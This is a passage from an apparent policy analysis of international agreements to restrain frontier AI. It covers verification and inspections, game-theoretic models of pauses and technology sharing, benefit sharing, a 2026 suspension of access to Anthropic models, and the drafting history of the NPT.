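Limits on research are the hardest part of the MIRI draft to verify, and Scher's paper concentrates on them. Testing a research idea often takes very little computing power. Scher cites a study of the methods behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had created about half of the methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size.

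Relatively few people have the skills to advance the frontier, perhaps few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Organisations doing related work could register their plans in advance and accept full-time auditors, just as every American nuclear power plant has had resident inspectors since 1978. These auditors would answer to the verification authority, unlike the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have invited in.

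An AI could review an organisation's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect the organisation's other secrets. Inspectors would still need to know that the AI had seen all the code and that nobody had fooled it. Scher prefers automated methods for declared organisations but says that some of these methods need substantial development first.

A government could also use these checks to suppress legitimate research or watch its opponents, as Scher acknowledges. The scarcity of experts may not last. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project will need chips but hardly any specialists, so interviews will reveal much less.

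### Whistleblowers and challenge inspections

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people reporting violations and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, while nuclear safeguards contain no comparable protection.

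Inspectors could not, however, treat a lack of reports as evidence of compliance. A small military team may keep quiet out of loyalty or fear, and people in a country without a free press may have nobody safe to tell.

The draft also provides for challenge inspections to follow up reports. These let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members may demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. No member has ever done so, which suggests that governments hesitate to accuse each other formally.

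### Coe and Vaynman on transparency and security

Two countries that both want an agreement can still be unable to agree on inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why rivals seldom limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack, and sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

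After the Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq needed very wide access to be confident that no forbidden weapons remained, but the same access could expose the government's defences. The government had reason to fear this, since American intelligence used the inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services.

Data centres make this trade-off worse because they have so many uses. The same building might be used to train a company's model, process a bank's payments and run software for the armed forces. An inspector can count missile silos without learning how the missiles work, but to find out what a group of chips is computing, she may have to examine code and data, which could reveal commercial secrets or how the armed forces use AI.

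The chip register creates a similar problem, because it would reveal to a rival where a country's computing power is. Scher and colleagues say one advantage of concentrating chips is that they are easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement, but the government that owns them may see the register as a list of targets.

Some methods of checking reveal fewer secrets. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving certain factories, and X-ray some of them, without entering the factories. Measuring a data centre's electricity use and network traffic from outside is the nearest equivalent. This protects secrets well but gives weaker evidence, because permitted and forbidden computations can look alike.

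The MIRI draft would keep AI chips away from other computers where possible, and would use more automation and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues admit that other parties might consider these lighter checks unfair. Lighter checks also weaken the evidence from military sites, which a rival would suspect most. Better automated monitoring could ease the trade-off if both governments trusted the equipment, but they would first have to agree on who builds it.

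### Gan's model of a pause

An agreement that both sides can verify today may become harder to verify later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this problem for a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower that Gan puts six months behind.

The follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader's work and the rest from its own research. If the leader alone stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as the gap closed. During a joint pause, both countries stop making their models more capable but continue safety research. Either country could secretly resume work on capabilities.

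Gan gives each outcome a value. A country gets 2.5, minus the cost of monitoring, if both keep the agreement, and 1.0 if both race. It gets 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time, and 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats. Both do better by pausing together than by racing, but each is tempted to cheat.

Monitoring changes the choice. Let *m* be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce against a cheat, and *w* the number of months in which the other country can still respond. The chance that a cheat escapes detection for that long is e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. A cheat who is caught in time gets only the value of a race, 1.0. Keeping the agreement is therefore at least as good as cheating if

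2.5 ≥ 1.0 + (3.2 − 1.0) × e<sup>−*mw*</sup>

which means that *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383. If the time to respond halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring.

Both countries must also be willing to accept the monitoring. Each gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, and Gan assumes that monitoring reduces this gain by 27 × *m*, so neither will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Cooperation is possible only if that rate is enough to deter cheating, which with these numbers requires at least 6.9 months in which to respond.

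### The 18.9-month example

A pause in training does not stop countries from acquiring chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that cheated late in the pause would start from the same model as one that cheated early, but it would have more chips and would catch up with the paused leader in less time.

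| Months into the pause | Time to respond (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months the time to respond falls below 6.9 months, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models has not changed. Monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would be so burdensome that both countries would prefer the race, which is worth 1.0.

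The figure of 18.9 months is an illustration, not a forecast, because Gan had no evidence from which to estimate the values of the outcomes or the cost of monitoring. The result is very sensitive to these choices. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible until at least month 31.8, when too little of the planned three-year pause remains for a cheat to catch up, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The example also assumes that the leader can restart immediately, and a two-month delay brings the limit forward to month 10.9.

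Several other assumptions favour the agreement. One is that every finding is true, so no false alarm ends the pause. Another is that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats, although the leader's computing power is growing too. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the assumed cost.

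The model's assumption that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive success works in the other direction. In Gan's calibration, the leader would restart and pass a follower that overtook it, so the follower would still lose the race to the most advanced AI. The example therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to attack.

The standard of deterrence is also low. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still have a 68 per cent chance of escaping detection until it was too late. That much monitoring may make cheating unattractive on average, but a government that thinks a single violation could end in human extinction would want far better odds of catching it. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses. If monitoring also does harm by exposing secrets, as Coe and Vaynman's argument implies,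 the two countries would agree to less of it than they do in the model.

The mechanism depends much less on the chosen values. As long as computing power grows during a pause, warning time shrinks. Negotiators could respond by tightening inspections over time or agreeing on an earlier end date. They could also limit the growth itself. For example, the MIRI draft would let its Executive Council cap annual AI chip production.

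### Whether the leaders can exempt themselves

Under an AI bargain modelled on the NPT, inspectors might closely examine the states asked to forgo frontier AI, but examine the leading states only where those states chose. The best argument for this is that inspectors at a leading laboratory could learn how to build the systems the agreement is meant to contain. Nuclear inspectors would pose a similar danger if they examined warheads. That risk is a good reason to choose inspectors carefully and limit what they see, but it doesn't justify having no inspections.

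The reason for exempting nuclear-weapon states from checks applies only partly to the leading AI states. States that kept their frontier models would not have promised to forgo them, so there would be no such promise to check. But they would presumably promise something else, such as not publishing dangerous weights or not exceeding a speed limit, and other states could not verify those promises from outside. If the leading states promised nothing that needed checking, they would offer very little in return for the others' restraint.

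Exempting the leaders would also send inspectors to the wrong places. In Gan's model, the need for monitoring rises as warning time falls, and warning time is shortest where a country has many chips and is close to the frontier. A country with no large data centres would need years to build a rival to the leading models, unless it obtained the weights of one. Some inspection there would still make sense, because a foreign company could build an undeclared data centre on its territory. But if inspectors were assigned according to danger, most would go to the leaders, the United States and China. Assigning them this way would follow the kind of general principle Franck requires for treating states differently.

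The MIRI draft applies its inspection rules to every party, but it doesn't give the parties equal control over inspections. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites, while a third country could not. The two countries' officials would interview other countries' researchers and provide the auditors, and the American and Chinese governments would receive everything the agreement's technical body learned. The draft gives other members no equivalent right.

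*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes an alternative. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superintelligence. An international agency would employ the inspectors, and a majority of its 15-member council could approve a challenge inspection, so no state could block one alone. Ten council members would be elected to represent different regions, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other seats. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspections even harder to block, since a challenge inspection proceeds unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it.

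Inspecting the leading states on equal terms would require more than a text that treats all members alike. Checks would have to cover every site with more than a set number of chips, whoever owned them, including military data centres. Inspection teams would need trained members from states without frontier developers, and those states would need to see the findings, even if they could not see the secrets behind them. The leading states would have more to reveal and would probably pay more of the cost. In the Yudkowsky and Soares version, members would contribute on a scale derived from the one the UN uses.

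The leaders could start by voluntarily offering sites for inspection, as the five nuclear-weapon states have done, so that inspectors could gain experience before a treaty was ready. These offers would reassure other governments only if the inspectors chose which sites to visit and the leaders could not withdraw a site when a visit became inconvenient.

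## Access offered in exchange for restraint

A state that gives up a capability and lets inspectors in will want something useful in return. Under the NPT, that is help with civilian nuclear technology. The leaders in AI could offer money, chips or the use of their models, but an offer is worth less if the leaders can easily take it back.

### From Atoms for Peace to Article IV

The nuclear offer is older than the treaty. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and other fissile material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity, especially in countries short of power.

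The agency opened in 1957 as the IAEA, but the nuclear powers never gave it much material. Instead, the United States signed separate agreements with dozens of countries and supplied them with research reactors, fuel and training. Those countries therefore depended on a single foreign government rather than a shared stockpile.

Washington and Moscow added the offer of peaceful nuclear technology late in the NPT negotiations. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) recounts that by the end of 1966 the two superpowers had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons. States without the weapons objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states and wanted something in exchange. American intelligence had judged several of them capable of building a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers wanted those states in particular to join. In the second half of 1967, they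 began revising the draft to include the right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise to share it.

Dane Swango, who has studied the American role in the negotiations, denies that this was a trade. He points out that the United States had not committed to helping the states that renounced nuclear weapons and also shared technology with some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential to persuading the others to join. Both claims can be true, because a promise can persuade states to sign even if the state making it doesn't intend to deliver much. This gives states asked to forgo frontier AI a reason to want an agreement that specifies how much access they will get and when.

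Article IV contains neither. Much of the help that states receive comes through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which supports projects such as cancer treatment, pest control and the safe operation of reactors. Members pay for inspections through compulsory contributions to the agency's budget, but they fund technical cooperation mainly through voluntary ones. Funding is therefore more secure for the inspections that non-nuclear states accepted than for the help they were promised. States outside the treaty can also receive this help, as Pakistan does through its membership of the IAEA.

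### Supplier controls and the fuel bank in Kazakhstan

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied, using heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it claimed to have kept that promise.

The exporting countries responded by tightening their terms. In 1978 the Nuclear Suppliers Group published guidelines that urged restraint in selling technology for enriching uranium and for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. Most major suppliers also began requiring customers to join non-proliferation agreements. Rebecca Gibbons, whom Stafford and Trager cite, found that this persuaded some states to join the NPT. But it also meant the suppliers decided among themselves how much of the "fullest possible exchange" to provide.

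Suppliers could also change the terms of existing deals. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for thirty years to the Tarapur power station, near Mumbai. In 1978 Congress passed a law barring such exports to non-nuclear-weapon states without safeguards on all their nuclear activities, and the law covered existing agreements after a grace period. India accepted safeguards at Tarapur but not everywhere else, so the United States stopped supplying fuel and France took over in the early 1980s. The United States had a serious reason for the change, since India had tested a nuclear device since the 1963 agreement, but India still lost its supplier partway through a thirty-year contract.

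The IAEA's fuel bank is meant to make this kind of loss less damaging. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fuel one large reactor, at a plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan. Governments and a private foundation provided about $150 million for it. The bank opened in 2017 and received its uranium in 2019.

A state can buy from the bank if exceptional circumstances interrupt its supply and it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government. It must also have safeguards on all its nuclear material and no unresolved compliance problems. The agency's director general, not a supplier government, decides whether the state qualifies. Buyers do not have to give up the right to enrich uranium themselves. The bank is too small to replace a national fuel supply, but it gives a state time to find another supplier, and states know the conditions for using it in advance.

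### Whether civilian help spread nuclear weapons

Civilian nuclear help can give a state skills and materials that it could also use for a bomb. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that states that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a weapon, especially if they faced a security threat. Even help that seems harmless, such as training scientists, raised the risk. He also found that joining the NPT made a state less likely to start a programme.

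*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, examined whether states that received technical cooperation from the IAEA were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. States that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes producing fuel and handling it after use, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

The main objection to both studies is that causation might run the other way. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help first, and researchers cannot measure a secret intention. The results can also depend heavily on a handful of cases, because few states have started a weapons programme.

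Other scholars dispute which kinds of help are dangerous. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) attributes the spread of weapons to sensitive assistance, such as bomb designs or enrichment plants, rather than to civilian cooperation in general. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argues that a civilian programme makes a state more capable of building weapons, but also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives the state more to lose from sanctions.

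Fuhrmann's study and Brown and Kaplow's estimate what happens when a state receives more help. They don't show that the nuclear powers should have offered nothing, because without any offer fewer states might have joined the treaty and accepted inspection. The studies do give a reason to choose the kind of help carefully. In AI, training engineers and supplying chips would do more to help a state build its own frontier model than renting it a finished one would. Renting also carries some of this risk, because a customer can train another model on the rented model's answers.

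### Stafford and Trager's model of a technology-sharing deal

Stafford and Trager wanted to know whether rivals in AI could make a similar trade. Their model has two states, a leader and a laggard, and measures the gap between them in discoveries. The game proceeds in periods, each with three steps:

1. Each state chooses whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. Both learn whether the research has produced a discovery and whether it has caused an accident, which would harm both of them.
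3. The state that is ahead chooses how many of its discoveries to share.

The two states split the benefit of any discovery they both have, while the leader gets the full benefit of any discovery only it has. At a point neither state can predict, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on, the winner receives a benefit in every period and the loser suffers a loss.

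Under the deal, the laggard stops doing research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard receives technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is trying out new systems.

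The deal lasts only if each state expects to do at least as well by keeping it as by racing. Some laggards would give up the race if they were far enough behind, because ordinary discoveries are worth too little to them. The deal is harder to sustain with a laggard that would keep doing research however far behind it was. The gap may then have to be large enough that the laggard doubts it would win and small enough that the leader fears it might lose. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

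One example, which uses illustrative numbers rather than estimates for real AI, shows how narrow the range can be. Research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each discovery beyond the leader's existing knowledge has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough. If only the leader does research, the breakthrough takes 25 periods on average. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4.

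| Gap in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Would stop research | Would share | Deal |
| 3 or more | Would stop research | Prefers to race | Race |

In this example, the laggard's threat to race is credible however far behind it is. A period of research reduces its payoff by 1.25, including the expected harm from its own accidents. But the knowledge it gains is worth about 3.4 on average over time, even if it has no chance of reaching the breakthrough first.

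Lower stakes can make a deal harder to reach. If the loser's penalty is 1 per period instead of 4, the leader refuses to share, however large or small the gap, because it is not worried enough about losing.

### Money, monitoring and weak laggards

The model also shows why paying a rival to stop may fail. If the leader pays money and shares no knowledge, it moves further ahead with every discovery. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will leave the deal before then, and a leader that foresees the laggard's departure will stop paying even sooner, so the two may never agree. If the leader instead makes a single large payment, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge avoids both problems because it preserves the laggard's ability to race. Money can still work under some conditions,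 for instance if discoveries come slowly enough.

Stafford and Trager mention in a note that the leader could let the laggard use a model without revealing how it works. By the same reasoning, this would be closer to paying the laggard money than to sharing technology. The laggard would learn little about building a model, so the leader would have less reason to keep the service running as the gap grew.

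Imperfect monitoring makes a deal harder but does not always prevent it. In one version of the model, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is secretly doing research. The laggard still has to pay for the research, cannot openly use what it discovers and may cause an accident that reveals the research. If the breakthrough is far off or accidents are very damaging, cheating is not worth it.

In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the two agree that the leader will hand over one discovery every few periods. The laggard then only has to check that each one arrives. The deal can collapse through bad luck if the leader has nothing new when a discovery is due. In both versions, some parameter values still make a deal impossible. Stafford and Trager did not test what happens if neither side can see what the other is doing.

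The bigger difficulty for most of the states being asked is that the leader in the model shares technology because it fears a race or the accidents a race would cause. Restraint by a country that could not train frontier AI anyway reduces neither risk, so in the model the leader has no reason to share with it. Stafford and Trager see the same pattern in the NPT, where the superpowers conceded civilian help because several states might soon have built a bomb. The model therefore fits a deal between the United States and China much better than a request to Kenya or Bangladesh. Those countries would need something else to bargain with, such as a refusal to host unregistered data centres, or they would have to rely on the leaders' sense of fairness.

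### What the leaders could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways to share the benefits of AI: giving others the resources to develop it, access to finished systems, or part of the money it earns. Joint ownership could combine all three.

| What the leaders share | Value to the asked state | Main risk | How easily the leaders can withdraw it |
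|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Can pay for whatever the state needs most, but gives no control over AI | The state could spend it on a rival programme | Easily, by stopping future payments |
| Use of models | Current AI at a low initial cost | Misuse, which the developer can monitor | Overnight |
| Chips | The state can run its own services and train smaller models | Secret training | Not after delivery, but they can refuse replacements |
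| Model weights | The state can run and adapt a model by itself | Theft, and misuse that nobody can monitor | They cannot |
| Joint ownership | A vote and a guaranteed right of access | Knowledge spreads among the partners | Depends on who holds the weights and the data centres |

Leading AI states worry most about sharing the benefits that states asked to forgo frontier AI could rely on most. A state that rents out a model can use its control to punish a customer over an unrelated dispute, and Dennis and colleagues list such coercion among the main problems with benefit sharing.

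Money is the least dangerous option and may be the most useful to a poor country, where many people lack the computers and internet connections needed to use AI. It could come from taxes, company profits or shares in AI companies. Shares would partly solve the problem that Stafford and Trager found with regular payments, because the shares could rise in value as the companies pulled ahead. But the companies' home government could still block dividends to a foreign owner or confiscate the shares.

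Leading states give up less by providing access to models, and doing so can serve their own interests. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) advised the US government to help other countries obtain useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier computing power of their own. This resembles an exchange of access for restraint, but the other countries would not have agreed to the restraint. The help could still be valuable, but the more a country built on it, the more it would lose if the supplier withdrew it.

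Chips give a state more independence. They are the main incentive in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement and in *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), which is modelled on Eisenhower's offer. *Chips for Peace* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and its democratic allies, whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and withhold chips from countries that might undercut these rules. The benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation. As in Belfield's plan, the suppliers would have the most influence unless other members had a say in the conditions.

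### Joint ownership by the middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) recommends that "bridge powers" build frontier models together. These are countries other than the two AI leaders that have AI researchers, data and computing power but could not keep up with the frontier alone. The partners would share the costs, and each would have guaranteed access to the models.

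The plan faces a large gap in resources. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had AI computing power equivalent to about 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $500 million in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the computing cluster for it will cost more than $20 billion. They think the partners could manage this if they pooled their facilities and focused on better methods instead of matching American spending.

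They also argue that the talent exists, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent available to the partners, since it includes people from those countries who work for American companies, and citations don't show whether they would move home. The partnership would also need chips, mostly from American suppliers, so it would remain subject to foreign control for many years.

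A joint frontier project among middle powers would work against restraint because it would add another frontier developer, but the threat of one could help its members negotiate. In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard gets an offer when it is close enough to worry the leader. Several middle powers might get that close by combining their efforts, even if none could alone. They could then agree to drop their project in exchange for part ownership of an existing one. Belfield has suggested a frontier project shared by the United States and its allies, and a similar project with wider membership would give states that are asked to forgo frontier AI both access and a vote. Where the weights were stored would matter as much as the votes, because a partner would lose access to the model if another partner switched off the servers running it.

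### The loss of Fable 5 for eighteen days

Access to a rented model can end quickly. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was built on Mythos, with safeguards to stop customers from using Mythos's hacking abilities. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on the 12th, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

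Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the danger. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but considered the method narrow and said other public models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. The method was real, and Anthropic later said Amazon researchers had reported it, according to Reuters journalists Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

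The order made no exception for allies. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days of receiving an offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one, DW reported. G7 leaders meeting in Evian, France, that week discussed an exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners", according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called instead for "broad and inclusive" access.

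On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. The Commerce Department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, eighteen days after issuing it, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

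Foreign politicians drew similar conclusions from the episode. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong but it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said his side would not buy models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) records calls for European independence in AI from across the political spectrum, including from the French centrist Gabriel Attal and the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders. Such calls predated the order, since the EU had started a programme to reduce its dependence on foreign technology earlier that month.

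The United States had never promised other countries access to these models, so the episode is limited evidence of how it would behave under a treaty. Tarapur is the closer precedent, because the United States had signed an agreement and later stopped supplying under it. The June episode shows how little protection a customer has without an agreement. A single letter ended access worldwide that evening. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other government departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

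The brief duration is only partly reassuring. Most businesses can manage with an older model for eighteen days, but a hospital or power company that relied on the newest one to find flaws in its software might have been exposed to attack. If access had been part of a non-proliferation bargain, the states asked to forgo frontier AI would also have kept their side of it during those days while receiving nothing in return.

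A supplier needs the power to cut off a dangerous model, so an agreement could not sensibly guarantee uninterrupted access. It could define sufficient danger, require evidence and notice except in an emergency, and let an independent body review the decision. It could also require the supplier to keep an earlier model running. Earlier models kept running during the June order without such a requirement, because the government restricted only the two newest.

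Like the fuel bank, an international agency could protect customers against losing their supply. It could keep a copy of a recent model in a guarded data centre outside the leading states, and let customers use it if their supplier cut them off for reasons unrelated to safety. Unlike uranium, the model would soon be out of date, so the leading states would have to replace it regularly. They would also have to trust the agency to prevent theft of the weights, which is a lot to ask for the most dangerous models.

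### Chinese open-weight models as an alternative

A state asked to forgo frontier AI will compare the leaders' offer with what it can get without them. Its main alternative is China's open-weight models, which nobody can switch off once the state has downloaded them. Chatham House notes that while most countries depend on some American technology, others prefer China's open-source models. American start-ups increasingly use them too, according to Abecassis and colleagues.

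A downloaded open model only partly substitutes for frontier access. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that open models are more than six months behind closed ones overall, but only about three months behind in certain capabilities. A licence may limit what users can do with a model, and the state needs chips and skilled staff to run it. The developer can also choose not to publish the next version. Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to press for this once open models become dangerous enough, which would widen the gap.

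Under Beijing's offer, states can rely on the models already released but can't be sure of getting later ones. They could lose access to American models at any time. A state that rents an American model can fall back on an open-weight Chinese one if it loses access, but a bargain that banned open weights would remove this fallback.

Some invented numbers show what that might cost. Suppose a year's use of the best rented model is worth 100 to a country, a year's use of an open-weight model is worth 80, and there is a one in four chance that the supplier will cut the country off for the year. A country that can fall back on the open model can expect

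0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 80 = 95

A state that has promised not to use open models can expect only 75. To make up for the loss, the leaders would have to offer something else worth 20 or reduce the chance of a cut-off from 25 per cent to 5 per cent. A discount on the rented model would be enough only if it was worth 20. The loss would be smaller if the ban covered only the most dangerous models and left somewhat weaker ones available, as a ban aimed at cyberattacks or pathogens could.

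China's AI models therefore increase what the leaders must give in exchange for restraint, especially to states that have nothing to offer in the Stafford–Trager model. Even those states can host open models for others and refuse to help enforce a ban on publication, so the leaders need their cooperation.

That advantage depends on China continuing to publish its models, and Mallaby's proposed agreement between Washington and Beijing would stop it from publishing dangerous ones. The states asked to forgo frontier AI would then lose their alternative, and the two countries that agreed to remove it would be the most likely to sell them a replacement. These states would do better to settle the terms of access before such an agreement, while they have more to bargain with.

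## Consent, pressure and the right to refuse

A state can bargain over access only if it can bear the consequences of refusing. Refusing a request leaves a state's position unchanged, whereas defying a threat leaves it worse off. An offer would leave the state better off if it accepted.

### When pressure spoils consent

Whether a proposal makes someone better or worse off can depend on the starting point for the comparison, as the philosopher Robert Nozick showed in *Coercion* (1969). He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one morning proposes to skip the beating if the slave does him a favour. This is an offer compared with a normal day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave.

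Chip sales raise the same difficulty. Telling a Gulf state that already buys American chips to sign an agreement or lose access to them is a threat. China cannot buy the best American chips, so a promise to sell them in return for a signature looks like an offer. China would disagree, because it considers the export controls unjust. The United States can answer that nobody normally has a duty to sell, but that answer is weaker where it has already promised to supply a country, as it had for India's Tarapur nuclear plant, or where the customer has no other seller.

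Under Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force. A group of African, Asian and Latin American states wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure too. Western governments objected that this would put too many treaties in doubt, and the conference instead adopted a separate declaration condemning such pressure. A treaty that a state signed to escape a chip embargo would therefore probably be legally valid.

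Whether a state's signature carries moral weight depends largely on where the pressure to sign comes from. A patient who agrees to surgery because she would otherwise die has still consented, since the surgeon did not make her ill, but a pedestrian who hands over his wallet at gunpoint has not, since the robber created the danger. Likewise, a government that renounces dangerous models because it fears them has consented freely enough, but one that signs because a supplier threatened to stop selling it computers for its hospitals has not, at least if it had a fair claim to go on buying them.

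### How the NPT was drafted

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began as a proposal from a small state, Ireland, whose foreign minister, Frank Aiken, first raised the idea at the United Nations in 1958. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement in which nuclear states would promise not to hand over their weapons and other states would promise not to make or acquire them. The resolution did not call for cuts in existing arsenals or offer civilian technology.

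A committee of eighteen nations, with American and Soviet co-chairs, did the detailed work in Geneva. Five members came from each Cold War alliance, though France refused to take its seat. The other eight were non-aligned: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden.

The United States and the Soviet Union produced rival drafts in 1965. They disagreed mainly about a proposed NATO nuclear fleet, which would have given West Germany a share in running nuclear weapons. The United States eventually dropped the plan, and the two governments privately settled the wording on transfers. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts that left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

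The other governments then changed the text considerably.

| Subject | Draft of August 1967 | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | A hope in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith |
| Peaceful technology | A right to take part in exchanges | Also a duty on those able to help |
| Peaceful explosions | No article | Access at low cost |
| Regional nuclear-free zones | No article | A recognised right to create them |
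| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, then a decision by majority |
| Review | One conference after five years | Further conferences every five years if most parties want them |

Mexico proposed the Non-Proliferation Treaty's duty to negotiate disarmament, and Sweden pressed for regular reviews. America's allies Italy and West Germany did most to limit the treaty's duration. But many non-aligned states, including India, did not get the specific steps they wanted most from the nuclear powers, such as an end to weapons tests or to the production of bomb material. The treaty also contains no promise to protect states that renounce the bomb. The Security Council addressed their protection in a separate resolution, on which India abstained.

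On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to four, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. India, Brazil, Argentina and France abstained. India has never joined, and the other three stayed out for more than twenty years. The process therefore gave weaker states some influence over the terms and a real chance to stay out, though the two superpowers decided which changes to accept.

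The 1995 extension gave states less choice. The treaty let a majority of its parties extend it for everyone, and Canada collected more than a hundred sponsors for making it permanent. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, secured the decision without a vote, along with the promises on disarmament and a resolution on the Middle East. American diplomats had lobbied hard in foreign capitals. Venezuela's chief delegate, Adolfo Taylhardat, resigned when his government dropped its opposition to permanent extension.

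Non-nuclear states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to renounce nuclear weapons for 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide how long to extend the treaty. The decision to make it permanent also bound states that disliked it. They could hardly call the result unlawful, since they had accepted the voting rule when they joined, but other states had turned their 25-year commitment into a permanent one.

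### Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate

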